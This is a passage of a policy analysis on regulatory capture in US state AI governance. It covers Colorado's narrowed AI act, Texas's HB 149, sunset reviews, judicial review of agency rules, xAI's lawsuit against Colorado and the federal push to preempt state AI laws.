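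Consumer groups, by contrast, asked the office in July to close loopholes in the act. These groups were EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. At the hearing on 26 October, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility, although the groups also called the rules a positive step. Technology and banking groups asked for more changes at the same hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

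The office moved toward a position that business requested, but this record doesn't show that the request caused the move. The office had proposed both tests before the Chamber asked for one of them, and it may have thought the narrower test easier to defend in court. The cover letter's promise of lenient enforcement is less secure than the definition because it does not bind the office. Attorney General Phil Weiser's second and final term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to honor it.

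### The Texas bill

Texas narrowed its law before passing it. State representative Giovanni Capriglione's early draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* resembled Colorado's 2024 act and in places went further. It covered decisions about food, water, electricity and elections as well as jobs and loans, and it required a broad reading of its main chapter. Capriglione later filed a similar bill, House Bill 1709, then replaced it with House Bill 149, which became law in June 2025.

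| Subject | Early draft | House Bill 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None; the law bans particular uses |
| Discrimination | Unlawful treatment or impact | Intent to discriminate; unequal impact alone is not enough |
| Impact assessments | Twice a year | None |
| Who can sue companies | Attorney general, and consumers over banned uses | Attorney general |
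| Time to cure a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Council's rules | Could set standards for "ethical" AI | No binding rules |

The Texas council's purposes grew from three in the draft to eleven in the final law, which kept the word "ethical." Texas legislators left the mandate vague but removed the power that came with it. Colorado's legislators wrote specific duties and left the attorney general considerable power to interpret them. An interest group would therefore gain more from winning over Colorado's attorney general than the Texas council.

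The Texas discrimination rule requires proof of intent, which limits the law's use. A company can easily use a biased system without meaning to, so the attorney general would usually need internal documents or testimony to prove intent. This leaves little room for overzealous enforcement, but the law will also miss most accidental discrimination, which the assessments in the early draft could have found.

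### Whether narrow laws resist capture

A narrow law limits how far a regulator can drift, as the illustrative model above showed. The rule on "materially influence" suggests that a narrow law also makes drift easier to see. Anyone can compare the October draft with the statute and with the two tests in the August notice. If the 2024 act had taken effect and the attorney general had quietly accepted thin impact assessments as reasonable care, outsiders would have had little to compare.

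The 2026 act also requires the attorney general to tell legislators each January, from 2028, how many cases the office brought, how many cure periods it offered and how many companies missed them. These figures would help reveal lenient enforcement. But the reporting requirement expires on 1 January 2030, along with the cure period in the same subsection, so legislators may receive only two reports.

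A narrow law can also concentrate pressure. When an act's reach depends on a single phrase, every affected group has a reason to focus on it, as business and consumer groups did in Colorado. A regulator with many open questions might lose only some of them, but losing on "materially influence" would weaken every duty in the act.

#### Exemptions

Industries can also win exemptions while legislators are narrowing a law. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the 2026 act added accommodations for health care, insurance, lending, education and medical devices that were absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 act. The 2026 act covers seven fields, including health care and insurance, but most of its duties do not apply to health insurers or to hospitals and clinics operating in Colorado, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers that are subject to an existing Colorado law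 on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business.

There are reasonable arguments for both exemptions. The insurance law already deals with unfair discrimination by algorithms, and a second set of notices might only confuse customers. The case for the health exemption is weaker, because the federal law that defines who qualifies for it mainly covers the privacy and security of medical information. If an automated system refuses a patient, the patient may therefore get no explanation under either law, although a hospital must still explain automated decisions about financial help.

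An exemption in a statute is also harder to undo than a lenient rule. A new attorney general could replace the substantial-factor test after another round of comments, but only the legislature can remove the exemptions for insurers and health care.

#### Ageing thresholds

Lobbyists have little room to influence how officials apply a numerical threshold, but the number can go out of date. California periodically adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation. New York's threshold of 10^26 computing operations for frontier models stays fixed until legislators change it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and the state office could do little except recommend a new number.

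The June 2025 version of New York's law partly addressed this by covering some smaller models trained on a larger model's output, but the final law dropped that provision. A company below the threshold would have good reason to oppose any update, and it would get what it wanted if nothing changed, without having to influence the regulator.

### Capture or correction in Colorado

Industry, the governor and EPIC described the replacement of the 2024 act very differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports extensive industry pushback against the original act and quotes Governor Polis's complaint, made when he signed that act, that it created a "complex compliance regime". Some business groups also dislike the replacement. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, called it a financial services regulation "disguised" as a law on automated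 decisions.

EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new act removed important safety and testing requirements and exempted many of the organisations most likely to use automated decisions. It also noted that Governor Polis had supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which Weiser and dozens of other attorneys general opposed. Polis had pressed for the narrower law, and Weiser now enforces it.

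The way the act came about raises a fair suspicion. Westword reports that, with one exception, it was virtually identical to a draft from a policy group that Polis had convened. State Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told the newspaper that the new one was "not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that". He said it responded to the Trump administration's different approach to AI. Elon Musk's xAI had also sued over the 2024 act, and Weiser had agreed to delay enforcing that act.

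Industry clearly wanted the law weakened and worked openly for it, which satisfies the intent part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Whether the law moved away from the public interest depends on the baseline. The change looks like a loss when measured against the 2024 act's aim of preventing discrimination, but the 2026 act is also an enacted law, and both chambers passed it by large majorities. Industry's causal role is uncertain too. Business and the governor opposed the 2024 act, yet attempts to amend it failed in both the regular and special sessions of 2025. The legislature passed the 2026 act only after the lawsuit and the federal pressure, so lobbying alone is a poor explanation for the change.

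The argument that it was a correction also has gaps. The 2024 act never operated, so nobody knows what compliance would have cost or how much discrimination the assessments would have found. A legislature worried only about complexity could have exempted small companies or simplified the assessments while keeping the duty to report known discrimination to the attorney general. Removing that duty saved companies some paperwork but also deprived the state of information it would need to judge whether the narrower law is enough.

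Elected officials openly chose a weaker law under pressure from several sides, including industry. On this evidence, the change looks like neither capture nor a simple correction. Records of who drafted the policy group's text, and whose wording it adopted, could strengthen the case for or against capture.

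## Sunset clauses and periodic review

Colorado's legislators reconsidered their AI law in 2026 under outside pressure. A sunset clause schedules such a reconsideration by setting a date on which an agency or law ends unless the legislature votes to keep it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* describes two usual parts of a sunset law. One is an end date, which forces legislators to act. The other is a review of the agency's record, usually by legislative staff, state auditors or a special commission. The reviewers recommend whether to keep, change, merge or close the agency.

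A duty to review an agency is much weaker without an end date, because legislators can ignore a critical report and the agency carries on. With an end date, the agency closes unless legislators renew it, which also makes it easier to abolish. A group that wants to abolish a permanent agency has to get a bill through the legislature and past the governor. If the agency has an end date, the group only has to block the renewal bill, and one friendly committee chair may be enough.

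### How a Texas review runs

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. According to *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Woodard and Howe, 1989), its premise was that the state should end any restriction or regulatory agency the public did not need for its protection. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government, wrote a model law, and by 1982 thirty-six states had adopted some form of sunset.

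Texas followed in 1977 with a system that covers much more than regulators. Agencies typically come up for review every twelve years, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The commission has twelve members: five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. The lieutenant governor and the speaker of the house each appoint half.

The agency first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then examine the agency's work, take confidential comments from anyone it affects, and publish a report. The commission hears public testimony on the report and votes on its recommendations at a second meeting. Finally, the legislature considers a bill to continue the agency, and members can amend the bill like any other. If no bill passes, the agency closes, though it may get up to a year to finish its business.

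Staff must ask how well the agency enforces its conflict-of-interest rules, whether it does anything its statute does not authorise, and how far it involves the public when it makes rules, all of which bear directly on capture. The confidential comments may be just as useful, since a small company can complain about its regulator without the regulator finding out.

By September 2025, the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission had counted 603 reviews, 42 agencies and programmes abolished (about 7%), and 54 merged or transferred. An agency's work can continue even after the agency is closed. In 2025, legislators let the Texas Lottery Commission expire by passing neither of two bills to continue it, but the Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* explains that a separate bill moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department.

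The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it has received. The latest addition, about $135 million over five years, depends almost entirely on a forecast that the prison system will save money by placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner. That forecast may be right, but it is unrelated to whether any agency had been serving an industry.

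### Whether sunset laws changed outcomes

Sunset laws closed many state bodies at first and fewer later. *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (Daniels, 1994) reports 271 closures nationwide in the first six years and about 325 by January 1989, which leaves only about 54 for the slightly longer second period. Florida closed 90 bodies under its sunset law and created 104 new ones.

Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 more recent reviews in eleven states. Legislators ended the board or law under review in 104 cases (21%). But Ohio, which reviews large numbers of small boards and temporary committees, accounted for 79 of the 104. Without Ohio the rate was about 11%, and four of the eleven states ended no boards or laws.

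The evidence on whether sunset reviews save money is mixed. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that credited Texas with saving $27 for each dollar it spent on reviews, and Minnesota with $42. They also cite Jonathan Waller's doctoral thesis, which compared government spending per person in states with and without sunset laws and found no statistically significant difference. Baugus and Bose suggest that both results could be correct if wasteful states were more likely to adopt sunset laws and then caught up with the rest. A simpler explanation is that most of the closed boards were too small to affect a state's budget.

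Much larger claims come from a 2025 study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, which covers about sixty years of state data. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that real economic output per person was about 27% higher within ten years in states that adopted sunset laws. *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, the policy group that employs Quandt, gives a range of 27% to 60%. It is very hard to believe that closing some boards and reviewing others could have raised output this much. The average estimated gain also shrinks considerably when the researchers drop states that lack a good match for comparison. Their finding that gains tail off after about five years is easier to believe because it fits the early burst of closures.

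Another study, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, compared the fifty states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the level of regulation. This result is more plausible, but the level of regulation is a poor measure of capture, which can add rules as well as remove them.

Baugus and Bose think sunset laws survive mainly because they give legislators bargaining power. An agency's staff answer to the governor, who works full-time, while most legislators work part-time. Legislators can threaten to cut a department's budget, but that is a clumsy way to correct one small office inside it. A sunset date lets them threaten that office alone. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that a legislator had little chance of getting answers about an agency unless the agency needed the legislator's vote.

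On this account, a sunset law pulls an agency toward what legislators want. That is useful if the agency has drifted toward an industry on its own, but much less so if the industry also has the support of the committee that reviews the agency.

#### Why some states gave up

In a 2001 survey reported in the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), 32 of the 45 states that responded had tried a sunset process, and half of those had dropped it. South Carolina ended its sunset reviews in 1998 after finding that they cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes.

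Limited legislative capacity was another reason states dropped sunset laws. Daniels describes Richard Kearney's finding that these states, apart from Illinois, had legislatures poorly equipped for intensive reviews, with part-time members and few staff. Earlier work by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson had found that less professional legislatures were also more likely to adopt sunset laws. The legislatures that most needed help supervising agencies were therefore the least able to carry out the reviews. Texas also has a part-time legislature, but its commission employs its own staff, which probably helps explain why its system has lasted.

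### Licensing boards as a test

Occupational licensing boards decide who may work as a dentist, barber or plumber. They are a good test of sunset review because practitioners often sit on them and can gain when fewer people enter the trade. Reviewers also examine them regularly. In 2010, eight states applied sunset review only to licensing and regulatory boards.

A well-known example of regulatory capture is the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, beauty salons and shopping-centre kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry, but the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, many of them warning that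 unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The kiosks and salons stopped offering the service.

The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an illegal restraint on competition. The board replied that, as a state agency, it was exempt from federal antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three, holding that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises its decisions.

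The ruling concerns who sits on a board, which a court can check more easily than who influences it. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that capture can happen in many other ways and that courts are badly placed to identify it. None of the state AI bodies described above gives AI companies control over binding decisions, so the ruling matters mainly as a warning to legislators who might create a rulemaking board made up mostly of developers.

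Sunset review tries to address the same conflict of interest. Reviewers in Texas must ask whether a licence serves a meaningful public interest, whether a less restrictive rule would do, and how the licence affects competition and prices. The state's sunset commission also recommends, as standard practice, that governing boards include public members and ban conflicts of interest.

Legislators often accept advice to change a board, but they have rarely abolished a licence. The Texas commission reports that 80% of its recommendations for changes in the law have passed since 2001, but this includes minor changes, so the rate for abolitions could be quite different. A 2015 study by the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight occupations that states had stopped licensing in forty years. Texas has since eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit over two legislative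 sessions, in low-risk fields such as cemetery brokerage and guard-dog training, where practitioners are probably less organised than dentists.

Texas once let its dental board expire. Baugus and Bose report that the board had failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted with another board. But Texas has a dental board again, and its next sunset review is due in 2033.

### How an end date affects capture

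An end date can reduce capture by making an agency explain itself to people outside the industry. A reviewer can ask why a board rejects so many applicants, or why a regulator has never fined anyone. The possibility of closure gives the agency a reason to answer. Baugus and Bose describe boards that accepted public members and new regulations under that threat. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2007) argues that temporary laws also have informational advantages. Legislators can decide again when they know more, which is valuable for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

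But the renewal vote also gives organised groups a regular opportunity to change the agency. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use sunset bills to expand government. Legislators treat these bills as must-pass, so groups attach other demands to them. The foundation wants to remove the provisions that make the bills must-pass. An industry could also use a sunset bill to weaken its regulator, for example by offering to support renewal in return for a narrower definition or a lower fine.

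Legislators may also profit from the threat of letting a board expire. Baugus and Bose initially expected sunset laws to be mainly a way to attract donations and favours from the boards' supporters. Among the 25 states they had information on, only one had a deciding committee that was both more partisan than the legislature and included legislative leaders, two features they thought would make such deals easier. They concluded that the evidence was weak in many states. But they examined committee membership and did not trace donations, so their result does not rule the practice out.

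The licensing record may also be a poor guide to AI regulation, because the regulated group can have the opposite interest. Many licensed professionals defend their board at its review because it keeps out competitors. Frontier developers bear the cost of an AI safety office, and many would gain if it closed. An end date therefore threatens a captured licensing board but could help developers get rid of an AI regulator that is doing its job. A regulator under this threat might become lenient in the year before a vote without changing its published rules.

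The prediction would change if the largest developers came to see an AI office as a barrier to smaller rivals. They would then defend it the way dentists defend a dental board, and the review would be a good time for smaller companies to object.

A short lifespan could also make hiring harder. An engineer with offers from AI companies has little reason to join an office that may close within a year. Staff who join may start looking for their next job sooner, and the companies they regulate are obvious employers. An end date meant to prevent capture could therefore leave an office short of experts and more open to information capture. This is a prediction from incentives, and a state could reduce the problem by promising staff another job.

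### End dates for AI bodies

The existing AI bodies use quite different arrangements.

| Body | End date | Review | If legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI office | 1 July 2027 | None required before the date; yearly report by the office | The office closes |
| Texas advisory council of 2023 | Ended after its report | None needed | It stayed closed |
| Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, from 2026 | None | Not on the sunset commission's schedule | The council continues |
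| New York's DIGIT | None | Yearly report by the office from 2028 | The office continues |

#### Utah

The act creating Utah's AI office took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. The Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027 and changed nothing else in the act. The bill would ordinarily have taken effect on 7 May 2025, six days after the act was due to expire, and could start sooner only if two-thirds of each chamber approved it.

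The act now has an end date but no scheduled independent review. The Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026) lists it among provisions that will expire without a review unless legislators act in their 2027 session. Many other Utah laws do get a committee review, in which the overseeing agency must explain what public purpose the law was meant to serve, according to the Utah State Legislature's *Guidelines for conduct of review*. For the AI office, legislators will have the office's own annual report.

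The office's agreements to relax state laws for particular companies also give those companies, and others hoping for agreements, good reason to ask for the act's renewal. An agreement can last three years with extensions, so one signed this month could run past the act's expiry, and the act does not specify what would then happen to it. Few of these companies' customers will know that a vote on renewal is due.

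So far there is no sign that anyone has used the expiry date to weaken the office. The 2025 extension did not change its powers. Legislators rewrote the office's purpose and duties in 2026, more than a year before the act was due to expire, so an organised group doesn't need an expiry date to reopen a law. The 2027 session will be a better test, because companies now have some experience of what the office can offer them.

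#### Texas

Texas first set up a temporary AI body, then a permanent one. In 2023 it created the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to study how state agencies used AI, whether those uses infringed people's rights, and what ethical guidelines the state should adopt. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*, the council disbanded after submitting its report in December 2024, and its findings informed legislation the following year.

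A temporary advisory council leaves little time for capture. A company could try to influence its report, but could not build a relationship with the council over ten years. However, once the council dissolves, it cannot check whether agencies follow its advice.

Within months, legislators created the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, with a wider mandate and no end date. The sunset commission's September 2025 schedule lists 134 entities, and the council is not among them. The list includes an Alamo Commission whose law does not take effect until September 2027, so timing does not explain the omission. The Department of Information Resources, which provides the council's administrative support, comes up for review in 2037. Reviewers could look at the council then, but nothing requires a vote on its future. The council's tasks include evaluating regulatory capture, and an outside review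 would be a sensible check on that work.

#### New York

New York's frontier-model law gives DIGIT no end date, although Baugus and Bose list New York among the states that attach sunset clauses to particular laws. Developers who want to close the office will therefore need the legislature to pass a bill, whereas Utah's office could lapse without a vote.

Nobody outside the office is due to examine how it handles confidential incident reports. The legislature could order an independent review, perhaps after four years, by auditors with permission to read those reports. If the office continued by default, developers could not close it simply by delaying a renewal bill. Legislators could ignore the findings, but a published summary would at least show outsiders how often the office passed a report to the attorney general.

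## Judicial review and legislative approval of rules

New York's highest court struck down the state's indoor smoking rules in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). The court accepted that the legislature could give the Public Health Council the broad power it relied on. But the council had exempted bars and small restaurants to spare businesses money, a reason unrelated to health. It had also acted where legislators had repeatedly failed to agree, and had used little medical expertise. The court concluded that the council had made a political compromise that was the legislature's to make.

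DIGIT's statute covers frontier models, so if DIGIT wrote rules on bias in hiring software, an employer could challenge them under *Boreali* and would probably win.

### How a court checks an agency

Someone who wants to challenge a rule must show standing, which means roughly that the rule harms them and a court could remedy the harm. A company that has to obey the rule almost always has standing, but other people may not. In environmental cases, New York's courts look for a harm different from the one the public suffers. That test would be hard to meet for someone worried about an AI catastrophe that would affect everybody.

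The court then applies several tests, and Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions already show how challengers might use them.

| Test | What the court asks | Possible use against an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the statute | Did legislators give the agency this power? | Colorado's act asks for "types, categories, and sources" of data, but the draft rules require companies to name each source |
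| Procedure | Did the agency publish a draft and consider comments? | A final rule covers a subject that no draft mentioned |
| Arbitrary | Do the agency's reasons make sense on the evidence? | The agency has not estimated what the rule will cost |
| Unconstitutional | Does the rule violate a constitutional right? | A required disclosure forces a company to express a view it rejects |

Crenshaw raised the objections about data sources and cost in October comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, asking the attorney general for changes. The objections could also become grounds for a lawsuit.

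A court that finds a fault can strike the rule down, return it to the agency for better reasons, or forbid officials to enforce it. It does not usually ask whether the rule was the best one available. A lenient rule that an agency adopted to please developers would therefore often survive the "arbitrary" test if the agency's lawyers could supply a plausible reason for it.

### Who decides what a statute means

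Courts must also decide how much weight to give an agency's own reading of its statute. Under *Chevron* (1984), federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they may learn from the agency's.

*Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not bind state courts reading state laws. Some states had already ended judicial deference to agencies. Wisconsin's supreme court did so in 2018 and Ohio's in 2022. Florida's voters did so by constitutional amendment in 2018, and legislators in Idaho, Indiana and Nebraska followed in 2024. The six states with the main AI bodies differ widely on deference.

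| State | How far courts follow an agency's reading | AI phrase a court might have to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| New York | More where expertise matters, less for ordinary words | A "substantially equivalent" federal standard |
| Texas | A 2025 statute says courts need not defer | "Ethical", if a later law made it binding |
| Utah | Not at all on questions of law, under state supreme court decisions of the 2010s | Benefits that "may outweigh" risks |
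| Colorado | Judges decide afresh but may consider the agency's view | "Materially influence" |
| California | It depends on the agency's expertise, care and consistency | "Substantially replace" a human decision |
| Illinois | Courts give substantial weight to a reasonable reading | "Catastrophic risk" |

Ending judicial deference makes it harder for a captured agency to defend an overly broad or narrow reading of a statute. It also makes it harder for an independent agency to defend a strict reading, and companies can usually afford more lawsuits than advocates can. Ending deference therefore does not clearly protect against capture by industry.

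It may also matter less for vague laws than for precise ones. The Supreme Court noted in *Loper Bright* that legislators sometimes deliberately give an agency discretion, with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then checks only that the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned sensibly. "Ethical" looks like such a word, whereas "materially influence" has a definition that a judge can apply without help. Judges might well give more freedom to the agency with the vaguer mandate.

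### Whether an "ethical AI" mandate would survive

A company could also challenge the mandate itself under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars a legislature from delegating its lawmaking power without standards to guide the recipient. Federal courts require only an "intelligible principle", and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking one since 1935. In 1943 it accepted a law that told officials to license radio stations according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and in 2025 it upheld the charges that subsidise phone and internet service.

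Some state courts limit the delegation of legislative power more strictly than federal courts do. Many state constitutions expressly forbid one branch of government to use another's powers, while the federal Constitution only implies it. State judges have also worried about who receives the power. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court used the nondelegation doctrine against an organised interest, striking down a law that let a foundation run by cotton growers charge other growers for killing boll weevils, an insect pest.

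Two other cases involved laws more like a vague AI mandate. In 1978 Florida's supreme court struck down a law that let officials decide which areas were of critical state concern, because legislators had not ranked the resources they wanted to protect. The Texas AI council's eleven purposes are not ranked either. In 2020 Michigan's supreme court ruled, four to three, that the words "reasonable" and "necessary" gave the governor too little guidance for using open-ended emergency powers.

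These cases may not be typical. Daniel Walters (2022) compared state decisions in *Decoding Nondelegation After Gundy* and found that the wording of a state's test made little measurable difference to the outcomes.

The Texas council would probably survive a legal challenge because its advice binds nobody. An early draft of the Texas law was more vulnerable because it would have let the council set standards for "ethical" AI. Its defenders could have cited medical boards, which courts usually allow to punish "unprofessional conduct", but doctors have long-established professional standards that give that phrase a meaning, and AI developers have nothing comparable. A court could save such a law by reading "ethical" to cover only the harms named elsewhere in the statute. New York's judges would more likely uphold the mandate and then strike down particular rules, as they did with smoking.

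Under a separate doctrine, a law is unconstitutionally vague if the people who must obey it cannot tell what it requires or if officials can enforce it however they like. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the AI developer xAI argues that Colorado's 2024 act is vague because legislators left key terms undefined and let the attorney general, the act's only enforcer, define them by rule.

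These doctrines apply whether or not an agency has been captured. They can be used by a start-up against a regulator that is shielding incumbents, or by a developer against one that is doing its job.

### When a regulator does nothing

Courts are much better at reviewing what an agency has done than what it has failed to do. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against states for using drugs it had not approved for executions, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce, because an agency must choose how to use its limited staff and does not coerce anyone by declining to act. A challenger can overcome the presumption if the statute sets guidelines for when the agency should enforce. The Court left open what would happen if an agency gave up its duties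 altogether.

State courts often reach similar results under older law. A New York court can order an official to perform a duty that the law specifies, but it cannot tell the official how to exercise judgement. Colorado's procedure act lets a court compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld". It also lets anyone petition for a new rule, but leaves the response to the agency's discretion.

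Colorado's attorney general must adopt two sets of AI rules by 1 January 2027. If he missed the date, a court could probably order him to produce them, but it could not order him to make them strict. New York's DIGIT need only "consider" passing an incident report to the attorney general, so a court would have little to enforce if DIGIT kept a report to itself, even if an outsider found out and sued.

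Regulated companies and the people a law protects have very different access to the courts. xAI sued nearly three months before Colorado's act was due to take effect, before any rules or enforcement existed. In its complaint, xAI relied on Supreme Court decisions that let a company challenge a law without first breaking it. It also noted that the act gave private individuals no right to sue. A job applicant who never received a required notice would have had to wait for the attorney general to enforce the law.

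#### Livermore and Revesz's proposal

In *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (2013), the legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argued that capture can work by stopping an agency from acting, and that the usual checks miss this because they start when an agency proposes something. They suggested that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major federal rules, could also review agencies' refusals of petitions for rulemaking and press an agency to act where a rule's benefits would exceed its costs. They thought the office was harder to capture than a single-industry regulator because it deals with the whole economy.

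One reply is that the reviewer can be captured too. The pro-regulation Center for Progressive Reform counted the people who met with the reviewing office over about ten years and found roughly five from industry for each one from a public interest group. The count doesn't measure which groups got rules changed. Another reply is that petitions would let the groups with the most lawyers set an agency's priorities. Inaction can also be the right choice, for instance when a problem is too new for anyone to write a sensible rule.

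Livermore and Revesz were right about the gap, but their remedy would be hard to copy in the states, many of which lack a reviewer with comparable staff and authority. California's Office of Administrative Law checks whether new rules are lawful, clear and necessary, but it has nothing to check when an agency writes no rule. A cheaper fix is to write duties that a court can enforce. For example, New York could require DIGIT to forward certain reports within a fixed number of days.

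Legislators could also let private people sue to enforce the law. The federal Clean Air Act allows this, and in April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP used it to sue xAI, alleging that the company lacked a permit for its gas turbines in Mississippi. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed (Daly and Condon, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*, 2026). An official argued that enforcing federal law is the job of the executive, "not private interest groups". In October the department asked the judge to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

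If that argument succeeds, citizen suits under federal law will be much less useful against a reluctant government. The argument depends on the powers of the president, so it would not directly affect suits under a state AI law. Colorado's new act does not give individuals a right to sue, but Alston & Bird notes that they can still bring claims under the state's existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws.

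### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

xAI filed its suit on 9 April 2026. It argued that the 2024 act would force it to change what its chatbot, Grok, says on contested subjects, in violation of the First Amendment. The act excluded efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" from its definition of algorithmic discrimination, which xAI described as the state favouring one kind of discrimination over another. It also argued that Colorado was regulating conduct elsewhere, since the act applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. xAI has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado.

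The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It said in a statement (Justice Department, 2026) that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) that this was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation.

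Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, paused enforcement. A briefing by a law firm, McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, describes the court as blocking the act. But both xAI and Attorney General Phil Weiser had asked for the pause, and the judge did not decide any of xAI's claims. The order has three main terms:

- Weiser may not investigate or penalise violations that happen up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the law during the case.
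- xAI must make that request within 28 days of the final adoption of the state's rules.
- The pause also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session.

Because of the last term, the pause applies to the narrower act that Governor Polis signed in May. If the attorney general adopted final rules on 31 December 2026, xAI would have until 28 January to file, and the court might then take months to rule. The new act's duties still begin on 1 January, as Zweifel-Keegan wrote in late November. But unless the court changed the order, the act's only public enforcer could not act on violations from those first weeks or months, even after the pause ended. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) says the pause creates significant uncertainty about when the law will take effect.

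xAI may have less to argue about now. EPIC suggests that the new act removed enough of the disputed provisions to make some or all of the claims moot. The equal protection claim looks weakest, since the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. A claim that required notices compel speech could survive in some form, and McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new act.

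Weiser had doubts about the 2024 act before xAI sued, although his agreement to pause enforcement after the lawsuit looks suspicious. According to xAI's complaint, he had already called the act "really problematic" in August 2025. The April agreement also did the public little harm, because the act was not yet in force and legislators were about to replace it.

It is less clear why the agreement covered a law that legislators had not yet passed. Including it saved the parties from litigating twice, but nobody in the case represented the people the new law would protect. Chung wrote that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties". That was reasonable in April, but will be harder to defend if an employer ignores the act in January and Weiser's successor cannot investigate. The office also knows that, under the agreement, xAI's next filing is due within weeks of the rules' adoption. This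 gives it a reason to prefer cautious rules even if nobody lobbies for them.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Justice Department's intervention followed from an executive order of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and names Colorado's 2024 act as a law that might make AI models produce false results. It gave the attorney general thirty days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The department set up the task force on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

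The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. Other federal agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's not passing such a law or, if it already had one, signing a binding promise not to enforce it while it received the money. A state could therefore keep its AI law and quietly agree not to enforce it. Outsiders who saw only that the regulator brought no cases might blame the regulator or the industry.

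Two further federal steps could directly affect state offices. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, possibly including New York's incident-reporting requirements. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

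An executive order cannot repeal a state law. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws stay in force until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Congress has come close only once, in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed a shorter version by 99 votes to 1, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. The institute objects that the ban would have blocked state regulation without putting anything in its place. Its history of electricity and aviation regulation suggests that federal and state powers are better divided piece by piece, as problems appear.

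In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, drafted a different compromise bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and stop states from regulating model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

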